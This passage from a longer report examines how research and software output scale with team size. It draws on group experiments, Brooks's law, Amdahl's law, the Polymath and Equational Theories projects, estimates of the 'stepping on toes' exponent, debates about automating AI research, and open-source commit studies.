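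*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same kind of task, reports results in the opposite direction. It had 85 people work alone or in groups of three over video. On easy tasks, groups averaged 100 percent of the maximum score and individuals 94 percent. On hard tasks, groups averaged 90 percent and individuals 94 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence against Almaatouq and colleagues, because each group condition had only 21 people in seven groups, and the analysis treated them as 21 independent results. The hard version, with eight students and eight rules, was also much easier than the hardest one in the earlier experiment.

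A larger study, *The Task Space*, confirmed the original finding but showed that it does not hold for every task. It tested 1,231 people, alone or in groups of three or six, on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Groups again gained more from working together as room assignments got harder, but they gained less as Whac-a-Mole got harder. Across all the tasks, groups did better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93 percent of conditions, but better than its best member in only 26 percent. Groups did especially well when members could easily check whether an answer was right, as with anagrams, and poorly on moral dilemmas, where they could not.

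Adding members may not help even when a group outperforms its best individual. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment in which people worked out a code by testing equations. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. They also did better than pairs but did not clearly differ from one another, so the fourth and fifth members apparently added little, at least in reducing the number of trials.

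### Research across several universities

The experiments lasted minutes or hours and mostly involved strangers. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. They examined the relationship between the investigators' coordination activities and results such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students.

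Projects that coordinated more tended to produce more. Dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge among the investigators best predicted results. Projects that involved more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer results. In a statistical analysis, the lack of coordination accounted for this link.

These collaborations complicate the peak model, which treats every hour of communication as lost, because the projects with more universities apparently suffered from too little coordination. The two ideas are compatible if coordination takes time but people lose even more by skipping it. When each contact takes a lot of effort, as it may between distant institutions, people may make fewer contacts than the work needs. A team can then lose a lot of output even though its members spend little time in meetings.

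Cummings and Kiesler's earlier study of 62 collaborations suggests that the difficulty came more from the number of institutions than from the mix of subjects. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced the disadvantage only slightly.

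Slides from INSciTS, a network for research on scientific teams, list possible reasons. Researchers who work far apart have less informal contact, know less about what the others are doing, and face more delays and misunderstandings. Their universities may also have different teaching calendars, ethics procedures, intellectual property rules, and promotion criteria. Meeting in person can help with the distance but doesn't remove most of the institutional differences.

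Neither study randomly assigned projects to one university or several, so part of the association may have other causes. Researchers might collaborate across many universities when a problem is unusually hard, and members of a project that is going well may have more reason to share what they know. The number of universities is also different from the number of people. Adding a researcher down the corridor might take much less effort than adding one at another university, even though both add the same number of pairs.

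## Dividing a problem among many people

How much a team has to communicate depends largely on how its members divide the work. They can work independently if they can finish their parts separately, have agreed how the parts will fit together, and can tell whether a finished part is right. In the late 1960s, software designers began working out how to create such parts. Two online mathematics projects show how far the idea applies to research.

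### Hiding decisions inside modules

A module is a part of a program that one person or group can be responsible for. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program takes lines of text, makes every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

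The conventional division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifted versions, and others sort and print them. All of these modules work directly on the stored text, so changing the storage format means changing every module. The groups writing them also have to design the formats together before they can work independently, and Parnas expected this design work to be a major part of the job.

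In his alternative, one module stores the text, and the people writing the others don't need to know how it does so. Their code retrieves a character by its line, word and position, so a new storage format affects only the storage module. The groups have to agree on little more than the functions' names and inputs, so they can start working separately much sooner. Parnas's general rule was that each module should hide a design decision from the rest of the system, especially one that is likely to change. He also thought people could understand such a module without studying the others, which should help newcomers.

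Parnas offered this as an illustration and did not time anyone's work. He noted that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. He also found a mistake in his own division. He had fixed the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, and later saw that this ruled out some reasonable ways of building the program. People need to know which decisions may change in order to draw good boundaries, and they often learn this by building a first version.

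### Conway's law and the surgical team

According to Conway's law, proposed by the programmer Melvin Conway, an organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. If two groups that rarely talk to each other write a program, it will probably have two parts with a narrow connection between them.

Conway (1968) argued in *How do committees invent?* that any way of organising a team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to talk to each other to produce them have no channel for it. A manager who assigns people to groups before anyone understands the problem has therefore already made some design decisions, perhaps without noticing.

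Conway says the Harvard Business Review rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. Datamation published it, and Brooks later gave the law its name. Softpanorama, a website about computing, mentions a later Harvard Business School study that found distributed teams tend to develop more modular products. That fits the law, but managers may also be more willing to spread a project across sites when it is already modular.

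Brooks wanted one person, or a very few who agreed with each other, to be responsible for the design. He thought a system was easier to use, build and test when it followed a single set of ideas, and called this property conceptual integrity. He learned its value from a decision about OS/360. Ten designers said they could write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said they could do it on time and would otherwise have nothing to do. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late anyway, with a worse result, and he estimated that the flaws added a year to debugging.

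By Brooks's own estimate, the 150 people took as long as ten would have and left more work behind them, which is closer to negative returns than anything in his worked example of the late project. He also came to think that the 150 need not have been idle while the designers wrote, because programmers with a rough idea of what a system will do can already start on algorithms, internal structure and tools.

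Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programming teams like surgical teams. A chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs, writes and documents the program. A "copilot" knows all the code and acts as a critic and backup. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolmaker, a tester and an expert on the programming language. The surgeon settles disagreements, so the team doesn't have to negotiate compromises between parts written by equals.

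By design, a surgical team of ten writes less than ten people's worth of code. The gain comes when many teams work together. Brooks imagined 200 people in 20 teams, where only the 20 surgeons have to agree on the design, which cuts the number of pairs who must agree from 19,900 to 190. An architect above them would still have to keep the whole system consistent. Brooks had little evidence for this when he wrote, and could cite only one small trial of a surgical team, which had gone very well.

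### Serial work and Amdahl's law

Some steps have to wait for others, however well a team divides its work. Amdahl's law shows how much this serial work limits the benefit of adding people. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument about processors in the 1960s, but it applies equally to workers.

Suppose one person would spend a share s of a project on serial work, and the rest can be divided perfectly. With N people, the serial part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/N of the time, so

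speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

A project that would take one person ten months might include two months of serial work, which can't be divided. Ten people can do the other eight months' work in 0.8 months, so the project takes 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. A hundred people need 2.08 months, a speed-up of about 4.8. No number of people can finish in less than two months, so the speed-up never exceeds 5.

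| People | Speed-up, 20% serial | Speed-up, 10% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 |

Ten people on a project with 10 percent serial work finish sooner than a hundred people on an equally large project with 20 percent. A manager may therefore gain more by starting some of the steps that wait on others earlier than by hiring ninety more people.

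Returns under this law diminish but never turn negative, and they shrink faster than a constant returns exponent would predict. In the 20 percent case, comparing one person with ten gives an exponent of 0.55, and comparing ten with a hundred gives 0.13.

The law overestimates how much adding people speeds up the divisible part, because it leaves out training and communication. Applying it also requires knowing which steps are serial. People may know this when they build a tenth version of something familiar. In open-ended research, they may learn which steps depended on others only after they have solved the problem, so they can't calculate s when they are deciding whether to hire.

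### The Polymath projects

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public. As a test he chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. Roughly, if the board has enough dimensions, any selection of a fixed fraction of its squares, however small, must contain a complete line. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, but the proof used advanced tools from other branches of mathematics. Gowers asked for a more elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why the approach he had in mind would fail.

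Gowers did not divide the problem up. In the sociological study *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, Barany (2010) notes that this was a deliberate departure from online collaborations in which people take on separate sub-tasks. Gowers wanted participants to think aloud in the comments on his blog, and asked them not to go away and do calculations on paper. The ground rules, some of which *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes, allowed tentative and even incorrect ideas and described the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress".

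The project succeeded faster than Gowers expected. The group had a solution after 37 days and about 800 comments from 27 people, according to *notes on reinventing discovery the new era of networked science* (2016), which summarizes a book by Michael Nielsen, who set up the project's wiki. In his post *The Polymath project* (2009), Nielsen counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions and more than 1,000 comments after seven weeks. The group had proved the full theorem, not just the special case, by a different route from the one Gowers had suggested. Turning the scattered comments into a paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), took until October.

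Twenty-three people is a lot for a mathematical collaboration, but they did not contribute equally. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but said the number settled at a handful, all of whom he knew. In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, though almost everyone contributed something influential. A person who writes two comments in six weeks may be useful, but is far from equivalent to an extra full-time researcher.

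This concentration seems related to research itself. Tao also ran "mini-polymaths", in which people used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These problems are hard, but participants know that a solution exists and doesn't need advanced mathematics. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of project, which shared dozens of participants, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*. They found that a few people accounted for a considerably larger share of the activity in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths.

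One likely reason is the time it took to follow the discussion. Gowers remarked that the comments grew so fast that few people could commit to keeping up. The first project ran to 170,000 words, which would take more than eleven hours to read at 250 words a minute, and mathematics takes longer to read than that. Anyone who wanted to build on the latest ideas had to do this reading, because no one had a part that could be understood alone.

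Later Polymath projects had mixed results. In Philip Ball's *Strength in numbers* (2014), the mathematician Gil Kalai, who had run some of them, assessed Polymath 2 to 7 and Polymath 9. He thought two had led to interesting results, two had produced interesting approaches but no definite results, and three had barely got started. The article appeared five years after the first project, so it doesn't cover projects begun after 2014.

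Polymath 8 was the most successful of the later projects. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million, and the project set out to reduce that number. The number fell to the thousands within months and to 576 by the end of November. The project doesn't deserve all the credit, since James Maynard reached 600 that month by work he described as essentially independent. But Maynard thought the problem suited a crowd, because Zhang's proof has sections that are more or less independent, and people could work on whichever ones appealed to them. The participants also had a number to improve. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective, mentions another online group that used the Polymath format and started from a finished text. That group examined a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a famous problem in computer science,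 and largely agreed that its errors could not be fixed.

Tao told Ball that projects needing a truly new idea had not done well. Participants would collect the known techniques, work out why each failed, suggest a few speculative ideas and get stuck. Having more participants helped much less on these projects. He thought the format suited problems that people could break into independent parts, many of them within reach of known methods.

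None of this measures how much each additional person contributed. Nobody reran Polymath 1 with six people, so it could have had steeply diminishing returns, and the stalled projects might have stalled at any size.

### The Equational Theories Project

Fifteen years after the first Polymath project, Tao began a collaboration on an algebra problem that was easy to divide. An operation combines two things into one, as addition does with numbers, and a law is an equation that the operation always satisfies. The commutative law, for instance, means that x combined with y gives the same result as y combined with x. One law implies another if every operation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

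The Equational Theories Project took the 4,694 simplest equational laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, separate questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the project started in September 2024 and had settled every question by 14 April 2025. More than fifty people contributed, and 34 are named as authors.

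Computers did most of the work. A search through small examples refuted more than 13 million of the 13.9 million false implications in 165 hours of processor time. Many other answers followed from ones already known, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The contributors needed direct proofs or refutations for only about 600,000 implications, under 3 percent of the total, and programs produced most of those too. The project's output is therefore weak evidence of how productive fifty people are, but better evidence of what allowed strangers to combine their work.

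The contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a small core program that checks every step. A volunteer claimed a task by commenting on it, and an automatic system kept anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When the volunteer submitted a proof, the system ran the checks, and a maintainer reviewed the submission before adding it. Polymath had depended on moderators to read and integrate what people wrote, which would have been impossible with over twenty million statements. Bolan and colleagues note that many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the maintainers could accept a proof that passed without knowing whether a professor, an amateur or a program had written it. The same would be true of a proof written by a team of AI agents.

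Contributors could also work on a few implications with a single technique and ignore the rest. They did not need anyone's approval to try a new method, and a public dashboard showed how many questions remained. A method that failed on a hard implication might still settle a thousand easier ones.

The project still needed coordination. Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is the one people meant to prove, so maintainers had to review the definitions. They also had to review the unverified scripts that ran the checks and counted the results, welcome newcomers, create tasks and help people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues thought that having too few maintainers at the start had led to poor design choices that were hard to undo. In one case, contributors developed a theory that Lean's standard library already contained, and the project kept their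 version because replacing it would have taken too much work. The problem resembles the one Parnas described, in that early decisions were hard to change once many people's work depended on them.

Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to refute and formalise, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which runs to just over 4,000 lines. A very small number of the project's 22 million questions therefore probably accounted for much of the time it took. More volunteers on the easy questions would not have finished the project much sooner.

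### Specified and checkable work

The Equational Theories Project divided research among many people, although Brooks and Polymath might suggest that teams can divide only engineering. When it started, nobody knew the answers to most of the questions or which methods would settle them, and contributors invented some of the methods along the way. But they knew from the first day what the parts were and how to recognise a finished one. The Busy Beaver Challenge, which Bolan and colleagues cite as a close relative, was similar. Its volunteers analysed about 180 million tiny computer programs of a certain kind to determine the longest that one can run before halting, and they also finished with a machine-checked proof.

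How well a job can be divided depends more on whether people can specify its parts in advance and check them separately than on whether it is research or engineering. Engineering can lack both features. The specifications for OS/360 were part of an engineering project, but until the designers had made the main decisions, the 150 programmers had no settled parts to work on and no standard to check them against.

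To divide a problem among many people, having well-defined parts matters more than having a precise goal. Gowers's original goal was precise, and mathematicians can check a finished proof of the Hales–Jewett theorem. But the participants had no list of smaller results that would add up to a proof. They had to find those results as they went, and it was hard to tell which comments were bringing them closer. Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did only about as well as a simple statistical model, and the task was difficult for both. The participants may have been better judges, since the students had not taken part, but a newcomer to the project would have been in much the same position as the students.

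This agrees with the finding in *The Task Space* that groups did especially well when members could easily check an answer. But the comparison covers only a few cases, which also differ in other ways. The Equational Theories Project had better software, more automation and questions that needed less background knowledge. Its organisers also chose the problem because it suited a crowd. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a yearly programme, inspired by Polymath, whose organisers also look for approachable unsolved problems. Successes of this kind show that some research can be divided, but they don't show how much.

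A test also has to measure what people want. Ball describes an automatically scored competition for algorithms to map dark matter. The winners beat standard algorithms by about 30 percent, but David Harvey, one of the astronomers involved, said that none of the algorithms was ready for real data and that it was very hard to develop an algorithm written by someone from another field. The contest had divided only the part of the problem that could be scored among many people, and the astronomers still had to do the rest.

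A few people usually have to specify the parts of a problem before the others can start. The Equational Theories Project grew out of a question on a mathematics forum about two particular laws, and someone had to see that it could become 22 million questions of the same form. In Amdahl's terms, that step is part of the serial share. If finding the right question is most of the work, as it may be in conceptual work on alignment, the serial share could be large even if the remaining work is easy to divide.

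## Duplicated work and the limits of parallel research

A company can double its car production by building a second factory and running it exactly like the first. But doing the same research twice is mostly a waste, because people learn nothing new from a second copy of a finding. A research field gains from extra members only if they do different work. Duplication therefore reduces the benefit of adding researchers, even when nobody needs training or spends time in meetings.

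### Why a second copy is worth so little

Economists call ideas nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of office software. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that, for the same reason, a second team's work is mostly worthless if it writes the same paper or designs the same algorithm as the first. A second team can still be useful in some cases, for example by repeating an experiment to check a result that people doubt.

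Teams can also work on the same problem without duplicating each other by trying different approaches. Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance of success, independently of the others. Five teams trying different approaches have a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and ten teams have a 65 percent chance. If all ten try the same approach and it is a dead end, they all fail. Scherer concluded in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that more approaches are worth supporting when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to work. If each approach had a 50 percent chance, five teams would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success, and five more would add almost nothing.

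Some duplication happens because researchers don't know what others are doing. In a field with 100 equally promising problems, each of which one person can solve in a year, ten researchers who choose at random would cover between nine and ten different problems on average. A hundred would cover about 63, and a thousand would cover nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies output by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. With a shared list of who is working on what, the hundred researchers could cover all 100 problems, so the list would help as much as adding hundreds of people. The Equational Theories Project's system for claiming tasks was a list of this kind.

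A list doesn't help when people duplicate work on purpose. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) gives the example of a patent race, in which companies pursue the same invention because the first to succeed gets the patent. Competition for scientific credit could work similarly. Suppose seven researchers can choose among three problems worth 10, 4 and 1 units of credit. One person is enough to solve each problem, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the credit. Five will choose the first problem and two the second, since each can then expect 2 units. Nobody will choose the third, although it is the only problem where one more person would add anything.

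### Stepping on toes

Jones and Williams call the loss from duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. In Jones's model of economic growth, it appears as the exponent λ in

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. The rate of progress is the percentage by which technology improves each year. At any one moment the level of technology is fixed, so this is the same formula as output = a × N^λ, and λ is the returns exponent of a whole field. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

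A λ below 1 can have causes other than duplication. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho mention in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. A field that hired its best candidates first could have a λ of 0.7 even if nobody repeated anyone else's work. The exponent also includes the effects of communication and serial work, so it is better to treat it as a summary of everything that makes extra researchers less useful at a given time.

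Jones and Williams estimated a lower bound for λ using the fact that, in the formula, one more unit of research adds λ times as much as the average unit. They took the return on extra research spending to be at least 30 percent a year, and research spending to be at least 2.2 percent of US business output. If all that spending were as productive as the last dollar, it would raise productivity by 0.66 percent a year, but productivity grew by 1.25 percent a year. If research produced all of that growth, the last dollar was about half as productive as the average dollar, which makes λ about 0.5.

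Even with an exponent that low, companies can do too little research. In a typical run of their model with λ at 0.5, the best level of research spending was about 1.7 times what companies chose to spend. Companies ignored the duplication they caused, which raised their spending, but they also captured only part of the benefit of their inventions, which lowered it by more.

Other estimates are lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many studies and found an average λ of around 0.2, which means that doubling research resources speeds up progress by only about 15 percent. They found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be representative. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured resources by labour, so 0.2 may understate the effect of adding people.

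### Separating crowding from harder ideas

λ and β can both explain why progress lags behind the growth in researchers, and averaging many studies doesn't separate the two explanations. For example, from the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. One explanation is that the extra researchers contributed nothing. Jones interprets the same figures to mean that each doubling was harder than the last, so companies needed more researchers to keep up the pace.

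The figures for the whole US economy are just as ambiguous. Erdil and colleagues report that from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent. In the model, when both grow at steady rates, λ × 5.15 = β × 1.41, so β is about 3.7 times λ. Any pair of values in that proportion fits the averages, but different pairs imply different effects from suddenly doubling the number of researchers.

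| λ | β | Increase in the rate of progress if researchers double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 15% |

Jones gives a β of about 3 for the US economy, but only on the assumption that λ is 1.

Growth fluctuates too little to separate the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers, so the 67 yearly figures provide about as much information on this question as three uncorrelated ones would. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The usual 95 percent range would run from about −0.3 to 2.9, which is consistent with additional researchers doing harm, making no difference or bringing strongly increasing returns.

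Erdil and colleagues dismissed negative values as unrealistic, since they would mean that progress slows when research inputs increase. That is probably right for a national economy. But because this literature mostly assumes that returns are positive, its estimates can't be used as evidence against Brooks's law.

### Greenblatt's test of the exponent

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judges whether a value of λ is believable by converting extra people into extra speed. In a discussion of how much automation could accelerate AI research, another participant had suggested 0.4 as a middle estimate. At that value, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 multiplies output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, the same gain as making the original 100 work 2.5 times faster. Greenblatt found this equivalence fairly reasonable.

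If the exponent λ is 0.4, 1,000 researchers of average skill achieve only as much as one of them working about 16 times faster, since 1,000^0.4 is about 16. Greenblatt found this implausible. He thought a λ of 0.2 was even less plausible, because one researcher working four times faster would then match the thousand. His middle estimate was about 0.55 for the changes in the number of researchers he thought most relevant.

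These are intuitions, and nobody can observe a researcher working 16 times faster. Still, both of Greenblatt's judgements can be right if λ falls as a field grows. If λ is 0.8 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 from there to 1,000, the last tenfold increase still multiplies output by 2.5, but the thousand researchers now match one person working 100 times faster. λ also falls in the imaginary field with 100 problems, from about 0.82 between 10 and 100 researchers to about 0.20 between 100 and 1,000, because newcomers increasingly choose problems that somebody else has already taken.

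Greenblatt also suspected that the lower estimate included the effect of limited computing power, in which case it would be a different quantity from the one he meant. If experiments have to wait for computers, researchers who think faster must wait too, and there is no longer a simple relation between extra people and extra speed.

Greenblatt allowed for an exponent that falls as headcount grows in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares imaginary AI companies with 800, 4,000 and 200,000 researchers. The companies also differ in the speed and ability of their staff. Greenblatt wanted readers to use the loss from shrinking a company as a guide to the gain from enlarging it, so he compensated for diminishing returns by pairing a fivefold cut in staff with a 50-fold increase. This amounts to assuming a λ of 0.7 from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 from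 4,000 to 200,000. Headcount alone then multiplies output by about three at each step. Comparing only the smallest and largest companies would give a λ of about 0.42, which is too low for the first step and too high for the second.

### Trammell's limit on usable research

With a falling exponent, each extra researcher can still add a little, but Trammell argues that a field can also use only so much research effort at any given time. Usable effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or what he calls "parallelization technology", the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research. A field with 10,000 researchers and the means to combine the work of only 5,000 would progress as if it had 5,000.

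His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so adding engineers could speed up the work more. But somebody has to develop the simulator first, and adding engineers can speed that up only so much.

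Trammell sees two main constraints in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, the kind of serial work that Amdahl's law describes. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but it doesn't shorten the sequence of steps within each one. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

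Duplicated work matters for forecasts of what will happen if AI systems take over AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used a standard growth model to ask whether AI software could improve faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. Better software would let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but new ideas would become harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ, which reflects how well research can be done in parallel, to β, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers can estimate this ratio without knowing either value separately. Eth and Davidson found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, and concluded that progress could keep accelerating, although limited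 computing power and long training runs would slow it down.

Trammell accepts that this evidence is informative, but objects to extending the same relation to any number of researchers. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit makes no difference and the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
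- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

He does not claim to know which case is right. He thinks that in the past researchers were usually scarcer than the means of combining their work. If so, the historical data come from fields below the limit and can't show where it is.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find out when extra AI agents begin mostly to duplicate work or create coordination costs. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could also test whether better coordination tools raise the number of agents at which this happens.

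A larger group gets further in the same time and so reaches harder problems, which again makes it hard to separate λ from β. Letting the smaller group continue until it catches up could solve this. If ten agents need four days to get as far as a hundred agents get in one, both groups have faced the same increase in difficulty. In Jones's model, λ is then about 0.6, because ten times as many agents progress four times as fast, and 10^0.6 is about 4.

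The paper behind Trammell's article also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. People could have discovered two improvements at the same time if the two work independently, but probably had to discover them in sequence if one helps only in combination with the other. Either study would be worth doing, but the results would probably overstate how many agents could be useful in open-ended research, because training NanoGPT is well-specified work with a clear measure of success.

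### Three curves that start out alike

If the exponent λ is constant and above zero, output keeps rising without limit as a group grows, though more and more slowly. If there is a ceiling, output levels off, and adding people eventually stops helping but does no harm. Under Brooks's law, output peaks and then falls. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, draws on both of the stricter limits, Amdahl's ceiling and Brooks's communication burden.

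The table compares invented examples of each. The first column of results uses a λ of 0.85. The second assumes that 5 percent of the work is serial, which puts the ceiling at 20. The third uses the earlier communication model, with each colleague taking up 3.5 percent of a person's time.

| People | Constant exponent | Ceiling | Brooks's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
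| 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |

For up to eight people, the three predictions differ by at most about 10 percent, and Brooks's curve, which later collapses, is slightly ahead. At 25 people, the constant exponent predicts almost four times the output of Brooks's curve. At 34 people, the constant exponent's prediction passes 20 units, which the model with a ceiling never reaches.

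A study of teams of up to eight people would have trouble detecting such small differences, because teams of the same size vary in ability and luck. If their output typically varies by 30 percent, the average of ten teams is uncertain by about 9 percent. Any of the three formulas would fit the data reasonably well.

The curves also describe one shared piece of work, and a field usually has more than one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law that applies to enlarging the problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. When work on one problem has reached the ceiling, new recruits can work on another, and the field's total output will keep rising. This does little to help meet a deadline that depends on the first problem.

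Data from larger teams would help distinguish the curves, but managers don't choose team sizes at random. A manager who notices output falling will probably stop hiring or split the team, so few teams will stay beyond the peak for long. Records of existing teams could then show output rising with size even if Brooks was right that output would fall if a team kept growing.

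## What software data show about team size

Open-source projects keep a public record of who changed each piece of code and when, so researchers can compare the output of teams ranging from two people to more than a thousand. Two groups at ETH Zurich did this and reached opposite conclusions. One found that total output rises faster than headcount, and the other that output per person falls as teams grow. Later studies mostly support the second finding, but total output can still rise when output per person falls. Commercial projects are closer to the situation Brooks described, but the data on them don't show what happens after people join a late project.

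### Two opposite results

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi studied 164 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of people active in each window with the number of commits (saved sets of changes) they made. On average, commits grew as the number of active people to the power of 4/3, so twice as many active people made about 2.5 times as many commits.

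Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations for why larger groups produced more per person. The first is that commits trigger other commits, for example when one person introduces a bug and another fixes it. Some of the extra output is then repair work, which Brooks would have counted as a cost. The second is that a few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Larger groups would then produce more per person even if working together made nobody more productive. The size of this second effect can be calculated from how unequal the contributions are. For the Apache web server, one of the projects studied, this calculation gives an exponent of about 1.1, well below the measured 1.5.

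The faster-than-proportional growth occurred mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers. Sornette and colleagues suggested that coordination costs cancel it out in larger projects. They acknowledged that their sample favoured successful projects.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues responded with a study of 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. They counted anyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output by the number of characters changed. According to a reply by Maillart and Sornette, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2019), output per member scaled as team size to the power of −0.86. Returns therefore diminished very steeply but stayed positive. Total output grew as team size to the power of 0.14, so doubling a team raised it by only about 10 percent. Measured in commits, the gain was about 19 percent.

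### Why the methods disagree

Maillart and Sornette attributed much of the disagreement to sampling. Scholtes and colleagues chose popular projects with more than 50 developers, whereas 134 of the 164 projects in the earlier study had fewer than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite may hold for larger projects.

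Sampling explained only a small part of the difference. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied each group's method to both sets of projects. The table shows how many projects had an exponent above 1.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects. One likely reason is that the methods count people differently. Suppose a project has ten members. In a quiet week, two of them make two commits each, for a total of 4. In the week before a release, eight of them make four commits each, for a total of 32. Four times as many active people have made eight times as many commits, which gives an exponent of 1.5. But nobody has joined the project, and commits rose only because more of the existing members were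 active and each had more to do before the release.

A long window can mislead in the other direction. Suppose those ten people together average 18 commits a week and, over 42 weeks (about 295 days), ten strangers each send in one small fix. The team now counts as 20 people, but its weekly output has risen only to about 18.2 commits. Output per member has fallen by almost half, although the original ten are working as before. Scholtes and colleagues got similar results when they excluded people who had committed only once, but people who send in two fixes a year cause the same problem.

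Short windows are also biased because they include only people who made at least one commit. If many people make only one or two commits in a window, this minimum makes a low exponent harder to find. Scholtes and colleagues argued that this minimum means total commits must grow at least in proportion to the number of active people, but Maillart and Sornette gave a counterexample in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86.

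Gut and Goldman also found a problem with the average exponent. Sornette and colleagues had calculated an exponent for each 250-day period and then averaged only those that differed from zero with high statistical confidence, which tends to discard the periods in which extra people made little difference. When Gut and Goldman included the discarded periods, the average exponent fell by about 15 percent, which would reduce 4/3 to about 1.14.

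Scholtes's method was unreliable at the start of projects. Developers may work on code privately for months before publishing it, and the upload then looks like a burst of output from a very small team. When Gut and Goldman removed the first 330 days of each project, the number of projects with an exponent above 1 rose from 29 to 76.

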